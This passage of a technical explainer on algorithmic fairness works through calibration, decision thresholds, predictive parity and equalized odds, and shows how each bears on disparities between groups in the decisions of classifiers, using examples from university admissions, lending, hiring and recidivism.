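In practice, amplification depends on how predictable the outcome is. On credit-score data for Black and white Americans, Benger and Ligett's most accurate passing classifier has a PPV of 0.91 and an FOR of 0.23, which makes the output disparity about 1.5 times the base-rate gap. Many outcomes are harder to predict than loan repayment. Kizilcec and Lee describe a competition in which hundreds of researchers tried to predict life outcomes from years of survey data, and the best model explained only 20% of the variation in high-school grades. If a yes-or-no prediction explained 20% of the variation in a yes-or-no outcome, with half of all people selected and half of all outcomes positive, the PPV would exceed the FOR by about 0.45. If that classifier passed predictive parity, its output disparity would be more than twice the base-rate gap.

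## Calibrated scores and the thresholds that turn them into decisions

Calibration within groups is stricter than predictive parity because it requires each score to be a true probability. Yeom and Tschantz proved how closely this requirement ties the scores to the base rates.

### What calibration guarantees

They prove that if the recorded outcomes are accurate and a score is calibrated within groups, the difference between the groups' average scores equals the disparity between the groups in the true characteristic.

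The proof takes one line. Sort the people in group z by their score s. The group's base rate is the outcome rate at each score, weighted by the share of the group with that score:

pz = Σ Pr[Y=1 | Ŷ=s, Z=z] · Pr[Ŷ=s | Z=z] = Σ s · Pr[Ŷ=s | Z=z], summed over all scores s.

The second step uses calibration, which makes the outcome rate at score s equal to s. The last sum is the group's average score, so each group's average score equals its base rate, and the two averages differ by p1 − p0. Only the final step, inferring the disparity in the true characteristic from the base-rate gap, requires accurate records. If police re-arrest one group more often for the same behaviour, calibrated scores will on average reproduce the gap in arrests.

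At the university, calibrated scores must average 0.4 in group 0 and 0.6 in group 1, a difference of 0.2. The classifier with ε = 0.1 outputs 1 for 5% of group 0 and 95% of group 1, so its average outputs differ by 0.9, far more than calibration allows.

But changing the classifier's output values is enough to make it pass. Graduation rates are 11 in 18 among the students it selects and 7 in 18 among the others. If it outputs 0.611 and 0.389 instead of 1 and 0, it is calibrated within groups, and its average scores for the two groups are 0.4 and 0.6, as the theorem requires. The same students still get the higher score, so an admissions officer who accepts everyone with a score above 0.5 recovers the original classifier, with its output disparity of 90 points.

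### A threshold between 0.50 and 0.51

Yeom and Tschantz give an example in which half of each group has the positive outcome and the records are accurate. Everyone in group 0 gets a score of 0.5. In group 1, everyone with the positive outcome gets 0.5 + ε, where ε is a small positive number. Those without the positive outcome get 0 with probability 2ε/(0.5 + ε) and 0.5 + ε otherwise.

With ε = 0.01 and 2,040 students in each group, the scores are:

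| Score | Group 0: students | Group 0: graduates | Group 1: students | Group 1: graduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 1,020 |
| 0.50 | 2,040 | 1,020 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

Every score is calibrated. Of the 2,000 students with a score of 0.51, 51% graduate, and none of the 40 students with a score of 0 do. Both groups average 0.5, but a threshold anywhere between 0.50 and 0.51 selects 98% of group 1 and nobody in group 0. Because the groups are equally likely to graduate, all of this disparity is amplification.

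The scores contain very little information. They identify 40 students in group 1, or 2% of the group, who will not graduate. Without them, the group's graduation rate rises from 50% to 51%. The scores do not distinguish between students in group 0 at all. Yet the information about those 40 students is enough for the threshold to exclude everyone in group 0.

The theorem gives no protection here because it limits only the difference between averages, whereas a thresholded decision depends only on which side of the line each score falls. Total variation distance, the measure behind output disparity, also doesn't depend on how far apart the scores are. It is already at its maximum of 100 points before anyone sets a threshold, because the groups have no score in common. Applying the same rule to everyone can merge scores but cannot separate people who had the same score, so it never increases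 this distance. A limit on the total variation distance between the groups' scores would therefore still hold after a threshold is applied, unlike a limit on the difference between their averages.

The example has a technical weakness because nobody in group 0 has a score of 0.51, which leaves the calibration test nothing to compare at that score. Yeom and Tschantz took care to avoid such empty categories in their proof about predictive parity, but they allow them here. Reassigning some scores fixes this. Suppose that in group 0, 100 students, 51 of whom will graduate, receive a score of 0.51, and two who will not graduate receive a score of 0. In group 1, 102 students, half of whom will graduate, move to a score of 0.50, including two who previously had a score of 0. Each score then occurs in both groups and is correct in both. The threshold now selects 4.9% of group 0 and 93.1% of group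 1, a disparity of 88 percentage points.

Calibration limits the disparity when the threshold is far from the base rates, so the danger is greatest when the threshold is close to them. If a group's base rate, and therefore its average score, is p, the share of the group with a score of t or more cannot exceed p/t, since otherwise those people alone would push the average above p. In a group with a base rate of 50%, at most 62.5% can have a score of 0.8 or more. At a threshold of 0.51 the limit is 98%, which group 1 in the example reaches exactly.

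### What rounding adds to a score

The 0.50/0.51 model would have to be built deliberately, but *Mind the Gap* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2024) describes a case that could arise by accident. A company automates its hiring using records of past decisions, in which recruiters hired 49% of the women and 51% of the men. The only feature in the data is gender. The best possible score is then 0.49 for every woman and 0.51 for every man, and the most accurate yes-or-no rule is to hire anyone with a score of at least 0.5. The company now hires every man and no women. The gap in hiring rates has grown from 2 percentage points to 100, although the scores are perfectly calibrated and the company only wanted accurate predictions.

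Plecko and Bareinboim measure the effect of the threshold with a quantity that they call the margin complement. For a person with score S and a threshold t, it is

M = 1(S ≥ t) − S,

where 1(S ≥ t) is 1 if the person's score reaches the threshold and 0 if it does not. The margin complement is thus the amount that rounding adds to the score. It is +0.49 for each man in the example and −0.49 for each woman. Averaging over each group gives

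output disparity = difference in average score + difference in average margin complement.

For the company, this is 2 + 98 = 100 points. If the scores are calibrated, the first term is the base-rate gap, so the second term is the amount the threshold adds to or subtracts from that gap.

The second term can be negative, a case that Plecko and Bareinboim call bias amelioration. Suppose 70% of borrowers in one group repay their loans and 90% in another do, and a bank knows only each applicant's group. If the bank lends to everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, it lends to every applicant. The threshold rounds both groups' scores up to 100%, adding 30 points to the first group's and 10 to the second's, so the 20-point gap disappears.

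Plecko and Bareinboim also extend the hiring example with a qualification, w, that raises an applicant's chances. With one choice of numbers, a woman's score is 0.1 + 0.5w and a man's is 0.2 + 0.5w, and w averages 0.5 among women and 0.6 among men. The base rates are 35% for women and 50% for men. If w is 1 for applicants with a PhD and 0 for the rest, women score 0.1 or 0.6 and men score 0.2 or 0.7. The threshold of 0.5 selects exactly the applicants with a PhD, who are 50% of the women and 60% of the men, so the gap shrinks from 15 points in the base rates to 10 in the selection rates.

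Now let w be continuous, spread evenly from 0 to 1 for women and from 0.1 to 1.1 for men. Women need a w of at least 0.8 to be hired and men need at least 0.6, so 20% of women and 50% of men are hired, and the gap doubles to 30 points. (The paper describes w as a PhD, but its formula for the disparity fits only the continuous version.) The base rates are the same in both versions, but in the first version nobody's score is close enough to 0.5 for men's extra 0.1 to matter. Whether a threshold widens or narrows a gap therefore depends on how many people in each group score close to it.

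### Three data sets

Plecko and Bareinboim then applied their method to hospital, court and census data. They divided each disparity into three parts. The direct effect comes from group membership. The indirect effect runs through characteristics that the group may influence, such as education. The spurious effect comes from background factors that are only correlated with group membership, such as age. For each part, they estimated how much of the disparity in decisions comes from the disparity in outcomes and how much comes from the threshold. The division relies on a causal diagram and assumes that no hidden common causes distort it.

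The hospital data come from intensive care patients in Boston. The outcome was dying in hospital or staying in intensive care for more than ten days, and the rule kept the half of patients with the highest predicted risk in the most acute unit. The direct effect made Black patients less likely than white patients to get a place there, and the threshold added to it. The threshold also amplified the inherited differences in the indirect and spurious effects, whichever group those effects favour. Plecko and Bareinboim read both as favouring Black patients, but this is doubtful because they interpret a negative indirect effect in the opposite way in the census data.

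The court example uses COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, with a threshold at a 50% probability of reoffending within two years. Race had a statistically significant direct effect on the score but not on recorded reoffending, so the score was defective before anyone applied a threshold. The threshold then made its own pronounced contribution to all three effects (direct, indirect and spurious), and it worsened the indirect and spurious differences between white and non-white defendants.

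In an example using 2018 census data, an imagined government department gives a starting bonus to new employees who have more than a 50% chance of earning above the median of $50,000. The direct effect favoured men, and the threshold again added to it. The indirect effect also favoured men, but the threshold's contribution to it was not statistically significant.

Thresholds amplified disparities in all three data sets, but Plecko and Bareinboim chose the decision rules themselves, and another cutoff could have given a different result. In the hospital and court data, they traced much of the direct effect to a small minority of people, whose cases an auditor could examine individually.

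### Coarse scores and unequal information

The hiring example is extreme because the score takes only two values, one for each group, so everyone in a group falls on the same side of any threshold. With more features, scores would vary within each group, and a threshold would divide each group instead of separating one group from the other.

Calibrated scores can vary within a group only as much as the model's information about its members allows. If the model has no useful information about them, the only calibrated score it can give them is the group's base rate. Suppose two groups both have a base rate of 50%. A model has no useful information about individuals in group 0, so it gives them all 0.5. It has more information about group 1, and gives half of its members 0.8 and the other half 0.2. A threshold of 0.6 selects half of group 1 and nobody in group 0, while a threshold of 0.4 selects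 half of group 1 and everyone in group 0. Poor information therefore hurts a group when places are scarce and the threshold is high, but helps it when the threshold is low.

Bachmat and Livni Navon studied high thresholds in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026). Their examples include research grants, where funders know less about newly appointed academics than about established ones, and programmes for gifted children, where a city may know more about pupils at some schools than at others. In one simulation, they drew the risk scores of two equally large groups from bell curves centred on 5%, with twice the variance in the group that the model could predict better. When only the top 1% of people received the resource, more than 80% of the recipients came from the better-predicted group. The simulation does not fully isolate the effect of variance, because it raised all negative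 scores to zero, which left the groups with somewhat different average risks.

A second simulation by Bachmat and Livni Navon removes this problem. Both groups have an average risk of 0.235%, and the variance is ten times as large in the better-predicted group. The allocation that reaches the most people with the outcome gives the whole resource to the better-predicted group, but it reaches only about 7% of the people with the outcome.

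Output disparity, the difference in selection rates, can be small even when one group is excluded entirely. If a resource is available for 1% of the population, and the better-predicted group has a selection rate of 2% while the other group has a rate of zero, the difference is only 2 points. The ratio of the two rates, which the four-fifths rule uses, is zero and makes the exclusion clear. The difference is bound to be small when very few people are selected, so an auditor should look at the ratio as well.

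*The Accuracy Trap* (2026) uses ratios for this reason. Its simulation has two groups of 10,000 people whose underlying risks follow bell curves of equal width, with group A's average half a standard deviation above group B's. A resource goes to everyone above a cutoff that depends on how scarce it is. If the predictions are perfect, these settings imply the following selection rates:

| Share of everyone selected | Group A | Group B | Difference | Ratio |
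|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59.9% | 40.1% | 19.7 points | 1.5 |
| 10% | 14.2% | 5.8% | 8.4 points | 2.4 |
| 1% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 1.2 points | 3.9 |

As the resource becomes scarcer, the difference between the groups' selection rates shrinks but their ratio grows. This happens even with perfect information, because a modest difference between two averages becomes a large relative difference at the far end of the distributions.

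The simulation also varies the quality of the predictions by mixing the true risk with random noise. At the lowest quality it considers, a correlation of 0.2 between risk and prediction within each group, the groups' selection rates are much closer, at 52% and 48% when half of all people are selected. Accuracy thus seems to increase inequality, as the paper's title suggests, whereas under predictive parity less informative classifiers amplify the disparity more.

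The two results are compatible because the noisy predictions in *The Accuracy Trap* are not calibrated within groups. People in group A have a higher average risk than people in group B with the same prediction. Calibrating the predictions within each group pulls each person's score towards their group's average. Because the predictions are so poor, the calibrated scores end up close to the two group averages, and a cutoff that selects half of all people selects 89% of group A and 11% of group B. Calibrating a weak prediction can turn a 4-point difference in selection rates into a 79-point difference, when the true risks would justify about 20 points.

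### Why one threshold breaks predictive parity

A calibrated score with more than two values can still produce decisions that fail predictive parity at a given threshold, as Chouldechova pointed out. If the score has only two values, calibration ensures that the resulting decisions pass.

*Fairness Metrics* (2020) explains this with a short equation showing that calibration fixes what each score means but not how many people in each group receive it. Groups can therefore differ in their average score above the threshold (the PPV) and below it (the FOR).

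The university's three bands illustrate this, with scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 for 300, 600 and 900 students in group 0 and for 900, 600 and 300 in group 1. Only two thresholds divide the students in different ways without selecting everyone or no one:

| | Select 0.5 and above: group 0 | Select 0.5 and above: group 1 | Select 0.8 only: group 0 | Select 0.8 only: group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 50% | 83.3% | 16.7% | 50% |
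| PPV | 60% | 68% | 80% | 80% |
| FOR | 20% | 20% | 32% | 40% |

The lower threshold gives unequal positive predictive values, because two-thirds of the students it selects from group 0 come from the middle band, compared with 40% of those from group 1. The higher threshold gives equal positive predictive values but unequal false omission rates, so neither threshold passes predictive parity in full.

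Either threshold gives 70% accuracy and an output disparity of 33 points, but neither satisfies predictive parity. The classifier that satisfies it by splitting the middle band differently in each group is equally accurate, but has a wider disparity of 50 points. Restoring predictive parity generally requires a different rule for each group, such as the group-specific thresholds that Zeng and colleagues derive.

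### Whether the threshold is to blame

Defenders of calibration reasonably reply that the scores in these examples are correct and that the threshold causes the harm. A hospital assessing a patient's risk needs the true probability, and how to act on it is a separate decision.

A different decision rule can remove the amplification. Suppose the university admits each student by a lottery in which the chance of admission equals the student's score. Each group's selection rate is then its average score, which by the theorem equals its base rate, so the output disparity is exactly the base-rate gap. With the three bands, the disparity falls from 33 points to 20, but accuracy also falls, from 70% to 62%. On average, the lottery rejects 240 students with an 80% chance of graduating and admits 240 with a 20% chance. Many people would find that unfair too, since a single threshold never rejects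 a student while admitting another with a lower score.

Decision-makers often have little freedom in choosing the threshold. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) treats it as a policy choice on top of a fixed, well-calibrated score, and weighs three aims: missing few high-risk cases, keeping the number of interventions manageable and reducing disparities between groups. But it uses the same threshold for every group, to comply with laws against treating people differently by group. It also calculates the threshold that would exactly use up the available capacity, which is where the threshold falls if capacity alone decides.

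In the 0.50/0.51 example, a university with 2,000 places for its 4,080 applicants would give every place to group 1. It would gain very little. On average, 1,020 of the admitted students would graduate, compared with 1,000 if it had chosen at random.

Missing features could also explain the magnified disparity. With perfect information, every calibrated score is 0 or 1, and any threshold between them reproduces the base-rate gap exactly. Yeom and Tschantz regard a failed fairness test as a reason to investigate, and they list "a need for better features" among the possible causes. But better information about only one group can increase the disparity. If the university knew nothing about the applicants in the 0.50/0.51 example, all of them would score 0.5 and no threshold could separate the groups. The disparity arises only when the university learns which 40 students in group 1 will not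 graduate.

The defenders are therefore right that calibration does not cause the disparity, but it is still not a sufficient test, because a score can pass it with poor features and any threshold. A lender could stop collecting useful information about one group, assign every member the group's base rate as a score, and remain perfectly calibrated. To catch this, an auditor has to check how widely scores vary within each group and how many people score close to the threshold.

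When a score is imperfect, Plecko and Bareinboim's method splits the disparity into a part inherited from the outcomes, a part due to errors in the score and a part due to the threshold. They propose that regulators rule explicitly on the threshold's part. US law lets an employer defend a practice that harms one group more than another if the practice is a business necessity. Under what they call weak business necessity, a decision-maker may pass on a difference that already exists in the outcomes, but the threshold may not add to it or reduce it. Strong business necessity would also permit the threshold's contribution. The company that went from hiring 49% of women to hiring none would fail the weak standard but could pass the strong one.

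## How equalized odds limits the disparity, and when the limit fails

Classifier B, which passes equalized odds, has an output disparity of 12 points, below the university's base-rate gap of 20. Every classifier that passes equalized odds has an output disparity no larger than the base-rate gap. Whether this rules out disparity amplification depends on how trustworthy the recorded outcomes are.

### The limit for a yes-or-no classifier

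In both groups, a classifier that passes selects the same share TPR of the people with the positive outcome and the same share FPR of everyone else, so the selection rates are

r0 = p0·TPR + (1 − p0)·FPR

r1 = p1·TPR + (1 − p1)·FPR.

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

r1 − r0 = (TPR − FPR)(p1 − p0).

For classifier B, the output disparity is (0.8 − 0.2) × 20 = 12 points. TPR and FPR both lie between 0 and 1, so their difference cannot exceed 1, and the output disparity cannot exceed the base-rate gap. A perfect classifier reproduces the gap exactly, and a coin flip, whose TPR and FPR are equal, reduces it to zero. Less informative classifiers shrink the disparity under equalized odds but enlarge it under predictive parity.

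The limit also holds approximately for a classifier that comes close to satisfying equalized odds. If neither the TPRs nor the FPRs of the two groups differ by more than some tolerance, the output disparity can exceed the base-rate gap by at most that tolerance. An auditor at the university who accepts differences of up to 5 points can therefore be sure the disparity is at most 25 points.

Equal opportunity, the weaker test that compares only TPRs, does not guarantee this limit. Suppose the university selected every student in group 1 but only the future graduates in group 0. The TPR would be 100% in both groups, but the university would select 40% of group 0 and all of group 1, a disparity of 60 points, or three times the base-rate gap.

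### The general proof

Yeom and Tschantz prove the limit for any number of categories. Equalized odds makes the distribution of predictions for a given outcome the same in both groups, so the probability Pr[Ŷ=ŷ | Y=y] needs no mention of the group. The share of group z that receives prediction ŷ is then

Pr[Ŷ=ŷ | Z=z] = Σ Pr[Ŷ=ŷ | Y=y] · Pr[Y=y | Z=z], summed over all outcomes y.

Let Δy be the difference between the groups in the share with outcome y. The groups' shares for prediction ŷ differ by Σ Pr[Ŷ=ŷ | Y=y]·Δy. Some of the terms in this sum may be positive and others negative, so its absolute value is at most the sum of the absolute values:

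output disparity ≤ ½ Σ Σ Pr[Ŷ=ŷ | Y=y] · |Δy|, summed over all ŷ and y.

For each outcome y, the probabilities of the possible predictions add up to one, so summing over ŷ first leaves ½ Σ |Δy|, the total variation distance between the groups' recorded outcomes. If the records are accurate (Y′ = Y), this distance is also the disparity in the true characteristic, so the classifier does not amplify it.

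A classifier that satisfies equalized odds behaves as if it applied one rule, possibly a random one, to each person's outcome, and applying the same rule to every group cannot increase this distance.

The second half of the theorem is that every perfect classifier passes equalized odds if the records are accurate. Yeom and Tschantz say that an assumption about the data "motivates" a test only if passing the test rules out amplification and every perfect model passes. Under the same assumption, predictive parity meets only the second condition.

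A score can also satisfy equalized odds, if people with the same outcome have the same distribution of scores in both groups. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) points out that applying any threshold to such a score produces a classifier that satisfies equalized odds. The limit on the disparity therefore still holds after thresholding, unlike calibration's guarantee.

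### Two assumptions about the records

The data cannot confirm that Y′ = Y, because nobody observes Y′. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, argued that every proposal for a fair algorithm relies on an assumption about Y′, usually an unstated one. They described two such assumptions, which they called worldviews.

The first worldview is "what you see is what you get", which holds that the records accurately reflect the characteristic that matters. The second is "we're all equal", which holds that the groups are alike in that characteristic, so any gap in the records has another cause. Friedler and colleagues allow small deviations from both, while Yeom and Tschantz use exact versions.

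The second worldview can also be a moral position. Someone may accept that the groups differ today but believe that decisions should ignore the difference because it comes from circumstances outside people's control, such as the quality of a neighbourhood school. Friedler and colleagues note that the mathematics is the same either way. Given the same test scores, a college might adopt the first worldview if it wants to admit the students with the highest present achievement, or the second if it wants to counteract class differences.

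Records can be wrong about one group in particular in many ways. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy, 2022) mentions a lender whose clerks are more lenient about deadlines with men, so women's payments are recorded as late more often, and a disease that doctors have underdiagnosed in some groups. For recidivism, Yeom and Tschantz cite evidence that police arrest Black Americans more often than white Americans for the same crime.

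### Biased arrest records

Suppose that there are 1,000 defendants in each of two groups, and half of each group reoffends. Police re-arrest 40% of the reoffenders in group 0 and 80% of those in group 1, and never arrest anyone who has not reoffended. A classifier flags 80% of the defendants who will be re-arrested and 20% of the rest:

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 500 |
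| Re-arrested | 200 | 400 |
| Flagged, among those re-arrested | 160 | 320 |
| Flagged, among the rest | 160 | 120 |
| Flagged in total | 320 (32%) | 440 (44%) |

Measured against the arrest records, the classifier passes equalized odds exactly, and its output disparity of 12 points is smaller than the recorded gap of 20. But the groups reoffend at the same rate, so all 12 points are amplification. This illustrates another theorem by Yeom and Tschantz, which states that a classifier can pass equalized odds and still amplify the disparity if the records are inaccurate.

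The true error rates are also unequal. If the classifier flags undetected reoffenders at the same 20% rate as people who do not reoffend, it flags 44% of all reoffenders in group 0 and 68% in group 1. An auditor with only the arrest records would calculate a rate of 80% in both groups.

Inaccurate records do not always lead to amplification. If the groups' true reoffending rates had differed by 15 points, a disparity of 12 would have been within the limit. The limit is guaranteed to hold only if the true disparity is at least as large as the recorded one, and accurate records are the simplest way to ensure this. A classifier that makes errors has a disparity below the recorded gap, so it can stay within the limit even when the true gap is somewhat smaller than the recorded one. Better predictions of re-arrest would shrink this margin by raising the classifier's disparity, until it reached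 the full 20 points.

### Equal selection rates and their cost

If the groups really are alike, the only way to avoid amplifying the disparity is to select them at equal rates, which is demographic parity. A perfect classifier would then do this anyway. The assumption that "we're all equal" therefore motivates demographic parity in the same way that "what you see is what you get" motivates equalized odds.

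Demographic parity prevents amplification under either worldview, since an output disparity of zero cannot exceed anything. Its drawback is a loss of accuracy when the groups do differ. Yeom and Tschantz average the accuracy in the two groups and prove that it can be at most

1 − ½ × (disparity in the true characteristic).

If the university's graduation records are accurate, the true disparity is 20 points and the ceiling is 90%. If the university selects a share r of each group, it must misclassify at least the difference between r and 40% in group 0, and at least the difference between r and 60% in group 1. These differences add up to at least 20 points, or an average of 10 per group. Selecting half of each group can achieve this minimum, with 90 mistakes among the 900 students in each group.

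This ceiling matters most when predictions are very good. In the earlier example with three bands of students, the university can select half of each group and still reach the maximum accuracy of 70% by taking the top two bands of group 0 and only the top band of group 1. Demographic parity doesn't reduce accuracy here because it changes only how the university treats students whose chances are even.

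Demographic parity raises concerns besides accuracy. Hardt and colleagues object that it would let a lender choose borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. This could easily happen if the lender had little data on the second group. Demographic parity also carries a legal risk. Yeom and Tschantz cite *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which the US Supreme Court ruled that an employer had discriminated unlawfully by throwing out the results of a job-related test because of a racial gap in performance.

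Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) show in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* that a classifier can rarely have both equal selection rates and equalized odds. If r1 − r0 is zero in the formula above, either the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR and the predictions are useless. In their example, 33% of a bank's experienced workers and 10% of its young workers repay their mortgages on time. A classifier with a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 30% in both groups selects 43% of the experienced workers and 34% of the young ones. The bank can bring both selection rates to 30% without changing the TPR, but the FPR must then be 10% for experienced workers and 26% for young ones, which violates equalized odds.

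### Allowing a fraction of the recorded gap

Yeom and Tschantz consider it unlikely that either worldview is exactly true in practice. They propose an intermediate assumption, that a fraction α of the recorded disparity reflects a disparity in the true characteristic. The matching α-disparity test requires that

output disparity ≤ α × (disparity in the recorded outcomes).

Setting α = 0 gives demographic parity. Setting α = 1 gives the same limit that equalized odds guarantees, without requiring equal error rates.

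Suppose the university counts anyone who eventually graduates as a success, and finds that half of its 20-point gap arises because students in group 0 more often need longer than six years. It would then set α to 0.5 and allow a disparity of 10 points. Classifier B, whose disparity is 12 points, would fail. A yes-or-no classifier that passes equalized odds passes the α-disparity test only if TPR − FPR is at most α. A low α therefore rules out accurate predictions of the recorded outcome, which is reasonable if the records are badly biased.

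α cannot be determined from the data because it depends on Y′. Yeom and Tschantz would leave the choice to "social research and public dialogue", and they calculate the effects of choosing wrongly. If the records are accurate and the university uses α = 0.5, its average accuracy can be at most 95%. If only a quarter of the gap is real, the same choice permits a disparity of 10 points when the true disparity is 5. People who disagree about how biased the records are will also disagree about α, although using the test at least requires them to state a number.

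The test also restricts α to values between 0 and 1, which excludes cases where the records understate a real difference. If doctors underdiagnose a disease in the group most affected by it, the true disparity may be larger than the recorded one. A perfect classifier would then fail the test at every permitted α.

### Errors that selection rates do not reveal

A classifier can have no output disparity and still treat one group badly. For example, it could select the 360 students in group 0 who will graduate and the 360 students in group 1 who will not. It would select 40% of each group, but its predictions would all be right for group 0 and all wrong for group 1. Yeom and Tschantz give a similar example with equal base rates to show that a classifier can be unfair without amplifying disparity.

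This classifier would pass both demographic parity and the α-disparity test, but it would fail equalized odds because its TPR is 100% in group 0 and zero in group 1. Comparing error rates therefore reveals a difference between the groups that a cap on the disparity cannot.

Comparing only overall error rates would not limit the disparity, however. If half of each group has the positive outcome, a classifier that selects everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0 is wrong about half of each group, yet its output disparity is 100 points. Equalized odds also rules out this classifier, because it compares false positive and false negative rates separately.

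### Adjusting a trained model

Few models satisfy equalized odds without deliberate effort. Hardt and colleagues showed how to adjust an existing score without retraining the model that produces it. Each threshold gives a group a certain FPR and TPR, and plotting these pairs for all thresholds gives the group's ROC curve. Passing equalized odds means finding a point that both groups can reach. For the three bands, with 1,800 students in each group, the thresholds give:

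| | Select 0.8 only: group 0 | Select 0.8 only: group 1 | Select 0.5 and above: group 0 | Select 0.5 and above: group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 33.3% | 66.7% | 75% | 94.4% |
| FPR | 5.6% | 25% | 33.3% | 66.7% |

Even with a separate threshold for each group, the university can't give both groups the same pair of rates unless it selects everyone or nobody. Equal opportunity is easier to achieve because, when scores vary continuously, separate thresholds are enough to equalize the TPRs.

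Hardt and colleagues propose achieving equalized odds by randomizing. Each group gets two thresholds. The university selects everyone above the higher one and nobody below the lower one, and holds a lottery for those in between. The lottery lets it reach any point on a straight line between two points of a group's ROC curve. The best point that both groups can reach has a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 30%. To reach it, the university selects everyone in the top band of both groups, plus 88% of the middle band in group 0 and 12% in group 1.

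The resulting selection rates are 46% and 54%. This 8-point disparity is 0.4 times the base-rate gap, as the formula implies. With a common threshold, the disparity is 33 points. Accuracy stays at 70%.

But two students with the same 50% chance of graduating now have very different prospects depending on their group. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* makes this objection in general terms.

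The 2023 paper points out that people in one group may be unable to get the odds available to the other, and that when a score falls between the two thresholds, the decision does not depend on it, however accurate it is. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) notes that others have found the reliance on randomization discouraging.

In most applications the adjustment also costs money. Hardt and colleagues estimated how much on a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the group. They modelled a lender that profits from borrowers with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting:

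| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Same threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Equalized odds is expensive for the lender here because the scores predict default better for white borrowers than for the other groups. The lender has to classify every group as poorly as the one whose defaults are hardest to predict. The exact figures are only illustrative because they count default on any account, which is far more common than default on a new loan.

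The adjustment may also hurt people it is meant to help. Weerts and colleagues argue that enforcing a fairness test in this way often fails to produce the fair distribution that motivated the test. One reason is that a positive prediction can harm the person who receives it, as when a borrower gets a loan they cannot repay. If the people in the three bands were borrowers, moving from the 0.8 threshold to equalized odds would give group 0 another 528 loans. The borrowers would repay 264 of these and default on the other 264.

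Hardt and colleagues recommend the adjustment only when better features and more data are no longer an option. Yeom and Tschantz offer no algorithm for removing disparity amplification because they think such an algorithm would treat a symptom without addressing its cause.

### The infra-marginality objection

Critics of equalized odds also doubt that unequal error rates are evidence of unfairness. With a common threshold of 0.8, the university treats all students with the same score alike, and every score is correct. Yet the TPR in group 1 is twice that in group 0, and the FPR is more than four times as high, because more of group 1's students, including those who will not graduate, are in the top band.

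Error rates are averages over everyone with a given outcome, including people whose scores are far from the threshold. They therefore depend on how risk is distributed within each group as well as on how the decision-maker treats borderline cases, a problem known as infra-marginality.

In *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, Camp (2025) proved that the problem is widespread. His theorem applies when people with the same score have the same outcome rate in both groups, and that rate rises with the score. It also assumes that the higher the score, the more common it is in one group relative to the other. The three bands fit this pattern, since group 1 has a third as many students as group 0 in the bottom band, equally many in the middle and three times as many at the top. Under these conditions, any common threshold that selects some people but not all gives the group with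 the higher base rate a higher selection rate, TPR and FPR. Camp found the same pattern in the COMPAS scores of Black and white defendants.

He also describes a hypothetical county where police start arresting many more Black residents for minor offences. These new defendants are low-risk and the score rarely flags them, so they lower the false positive rate for Black defendants. Suppose that the bands are risks of reoffending, and that police add 720 people to group 1, none of whom will reoffend or be flagged by the classifier. The discriminatory arrests lower the group's FPR from 25% to 12.5% and make the classifier look fairer, although nobody already in the group receives a different prediction.

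Hardt and colleagues anticipated part of this objection by constructing two situations in which the data on outcomes, groups and scores are identical. In the first, the score uses group membership, or a proxy such as the language spoken at home, to improve its predictions. In the second, it uses only income, which happens to differ between the groups. Only the first looks like profiling, but the score fails equalized odds in both, and no test based only on those data can distinguish the two situations. They conclude that a failure should prompt further investigation and does not prove unfairness.

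They answer the rest of the objection by arguing that the distribution of risk depends partly on the information the model has. With perfect information, any threshold between 0 and 1 would satisfy equalized odds whatever the base rates. With a threshold of 0.8, the university rejects two-thirds of the future graduates in group 0 because it cannot use its features to distinguish them from classmates who will drop out. Equalized odds shifts this "burden of uncertainty" from the students to the university, which can reduce it by collecting better data.

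The reply is persuasive where better data exist and the decision-maker bears the cost, but neither is certain. In the credit example, equalized odds also made lending more conservative, so borrowers of every race who would have repaid found it slightly harder to get a loan. The reply also does not help with the hypothetical county, where the FPR improves although the model has learned nothing new.

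The limit on output disparity holds for any distribution of risk, so infra-marginality does not weaken it. Infra-marginality also does not explain why a common threshold should turn a 20-point difference in graduation rates into a 33-point difference in selection rates. An auditor who accepts the infra-marginality objection could therefore stop comparing error rates and apply the α-disparity test with α = 1, which keeps the same limit. The auditor would then need another way to detect a classifier that is wrong about everyone in one group.

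## Why one classifier can rarely pass both tests

The output disparity is at least as large as the base-rate gap under predictive parity and no larger than the base-rate gap under equalized odds, so a classifier that passes both tests must have an output disparity equal to the base-rate gap. A yes-or-no classifier that makes mistakes usually cannot meet both tests.

### The proof for yes-or-no predictions

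Under predictive parity, the base-rate gap equals the output disparity times (PPV − FOR). Under equalized odds, the output disparity equals the base-rate gap times (TPR − FPR). Putting the second relation into the first gives

p1 − p0 = (p1 − p0) × (TPR − FPR) × (PPV − FOR).

If the base rates differ, dividing by the gap leaves

(PPV − FOR) × (TPR − FPR) = 1.

Each factor is a difference between two proportions, so it lies between −1 and 1. The product can equal 1 only if both factors are 1 or both are −1. In the first case the classifier is perfect. In the second, every prediction is wrong, and swapping the labels would make it perfect.

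Bayes' theorem explains this more intuitively. At the university, the odds of graduating are 2 to 3 in group 0 and 3 to 2 in group 1. A favourable prediction multiplies these odds by TPR/FPR, which is the same for both groups under equalized odds. For classifier B the factor is 4, so the odds become 8 to 3 in group 0 and 6 to 1 in group 1, equivalent to PPVs of 73% and 86%. The PPVs differ because the groups start from different odds. The difference disappears only when the evidence is conclusive, making the odds zero or infinite. The same holds for each value of a score, so a score that passes both tests in full must identify the outcome perfectly.

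### The exceptions

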